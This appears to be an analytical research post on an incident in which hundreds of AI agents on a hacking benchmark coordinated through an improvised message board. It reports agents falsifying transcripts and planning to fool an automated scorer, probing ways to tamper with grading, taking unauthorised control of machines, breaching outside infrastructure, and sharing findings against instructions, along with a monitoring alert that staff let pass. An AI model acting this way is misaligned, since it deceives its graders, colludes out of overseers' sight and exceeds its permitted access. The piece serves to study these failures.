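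A wish for a high score explains why agents faked evidence, which would be useless to an agent that only wanted a working exploit. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. Some agents also protected their own results. One invented a way for agents to send back information about the scorer after finishing, but removed its own version minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

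Other agents took that risk and volunteered for experiments that could end their runs or destroy their only chance of passing, so that the rest could learn from the results. Many had little of their budget left or believed that they were already disqualified. One agent that still had a very large budget reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero", and agreed to finish early. Believing it had little to lose doesn't explain why the agent helped. An agent that cared only about its own score would have gained nothing by helping, and could have used the others' discoveries without contributing any. The investigators noticed no free-riding of this kind.

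The agents' cooperation is hard to reconcile with Redwood Research's argument in May that copies of a reward-seeker, each wanting reward for its own task, have less reason to conspire. Either these agents were not reward-seekers of that kind, or such systems can cooperate for other reasons. Their willingness to end their own runs fits Sahil's prediction that self-protection will lag behind other abilities, though an agent whose run is nearly over has little to protect.

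The second explanation doesn't assume that the agents had any special interest in scores. In a discussion of a post from Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, one commenter suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do that. The order of events gives this some support. In the message board's first hours, most messages were about valid solutions, and the majority turned to tricking the scorer only by 10 July. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join in as their tasks got harder and their reasoning got longer.

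But an agent that wanted a high score would also have tried the honest route first, because it expected the scorer to check which route it had taken. The instructions ruled out every other method, and the agents discussed this restriction at length before breaking it, which is harder to explain if they wanted to complete the task. An agent that wanted to do what it had been asked could have reported that the task was impossible.

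The explanation therefore works only if the agents thought that passing the scorer *was* the task, and it then predicts almost everything that a wish for a high score would. The predictions differ when an agent considers tampering with the scoring program, because tampering could raise the score without completing the task, just as a student who forges her mark hasn't met the marker's standard. Some agents explored ways of tampering with the grading process, which slightly favours the explanation that they wanted a high score.

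The best evidence for the third explanation comes from OpenAI, which searched the records of training runs that had contributed to the research model and found earlier versions of much of what happened in July. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the page it was using had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. Such unauthorised exploration became more common as one of the runs went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but the more serious cases rose sharply.

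OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It believes the habit of collaborating spread to situations where nobody had asked for it. This explanation accounts for the volunteers better than the others do. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often took on a role in a shared project without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task.

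In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This suggests that something in the bare test environment also helped trigger the behaviour. But it doesn't show that the behaviour was a habit, because the same instructions could lead a score-seeker to expect that breaking out would lower its score.

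Simple habits can't explain everything, since the agents weighed risks, abandoned failed approaches and organised projects lasting several days. As with o3, the training records show which behaviour earned reward, but not whether the reward strengthened a habit or an interest in scores.

The reports therefore fit best with agents that had both a strong drive to pass, which either of the first two explanations could describe, and a trained readiness to cooperate, which neither predicts. They show much less sign of a secret long-term plan. Both found little evidence of agents trying to deceive human reviewers, although Wijk and colleagues warn that their scans could have missed some attempts.

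The agents could do far more damage together than alone. Wijk and colleagues think that some of what the group achieved was probably beyond any single agent of similar ability, however long it ran. OpenAI also missed an early chance to stop them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

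### Motives read from written reasoning

This was one incident, and its 700 attackers are not independent evidence, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and they read each other's messages. The mistaken belief in a second scorer spread through those messages, so the 97 agents that expressed interest in the scorer may partly have been repeating what they had read.

The investigators also had far more reasoning than they could read, in about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but could not rule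 out that it had. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to fool the scorer.

There are some reasons to trust what the agents wrote. They planned their forgeries openly in their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it. OpenAI also tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, which gives them less reason to make it look good. But an agent can be frank about its plans without giving an accurate account of its motives. An agent that writes about helping its "peers" may value their success, or it may have learned to write this way when it works in a group. It may also act on a belief about its grader without writing that belief down. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its newest model is harder to monitor, so investigators may have even less evidence next time.

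An experiment could separate the explanations better than more reading. Højmark and colleagues compared copies of a model that held opposite beliefs about their grader. Researchers could do something similar by giving agents impossible hacking tasks in a secure setting and telling some that the scorer checks only the flag, others that it reads the whole record, and others that nobody will keep the score. Agents that want a high score should hand in the flag at once in the first group and lose interest in the third. Agents acting from habit should keep probing their surroundings in all three.

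Nobody can currently run this experiment on the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, and told the investigators that even its own researchers could not query it.
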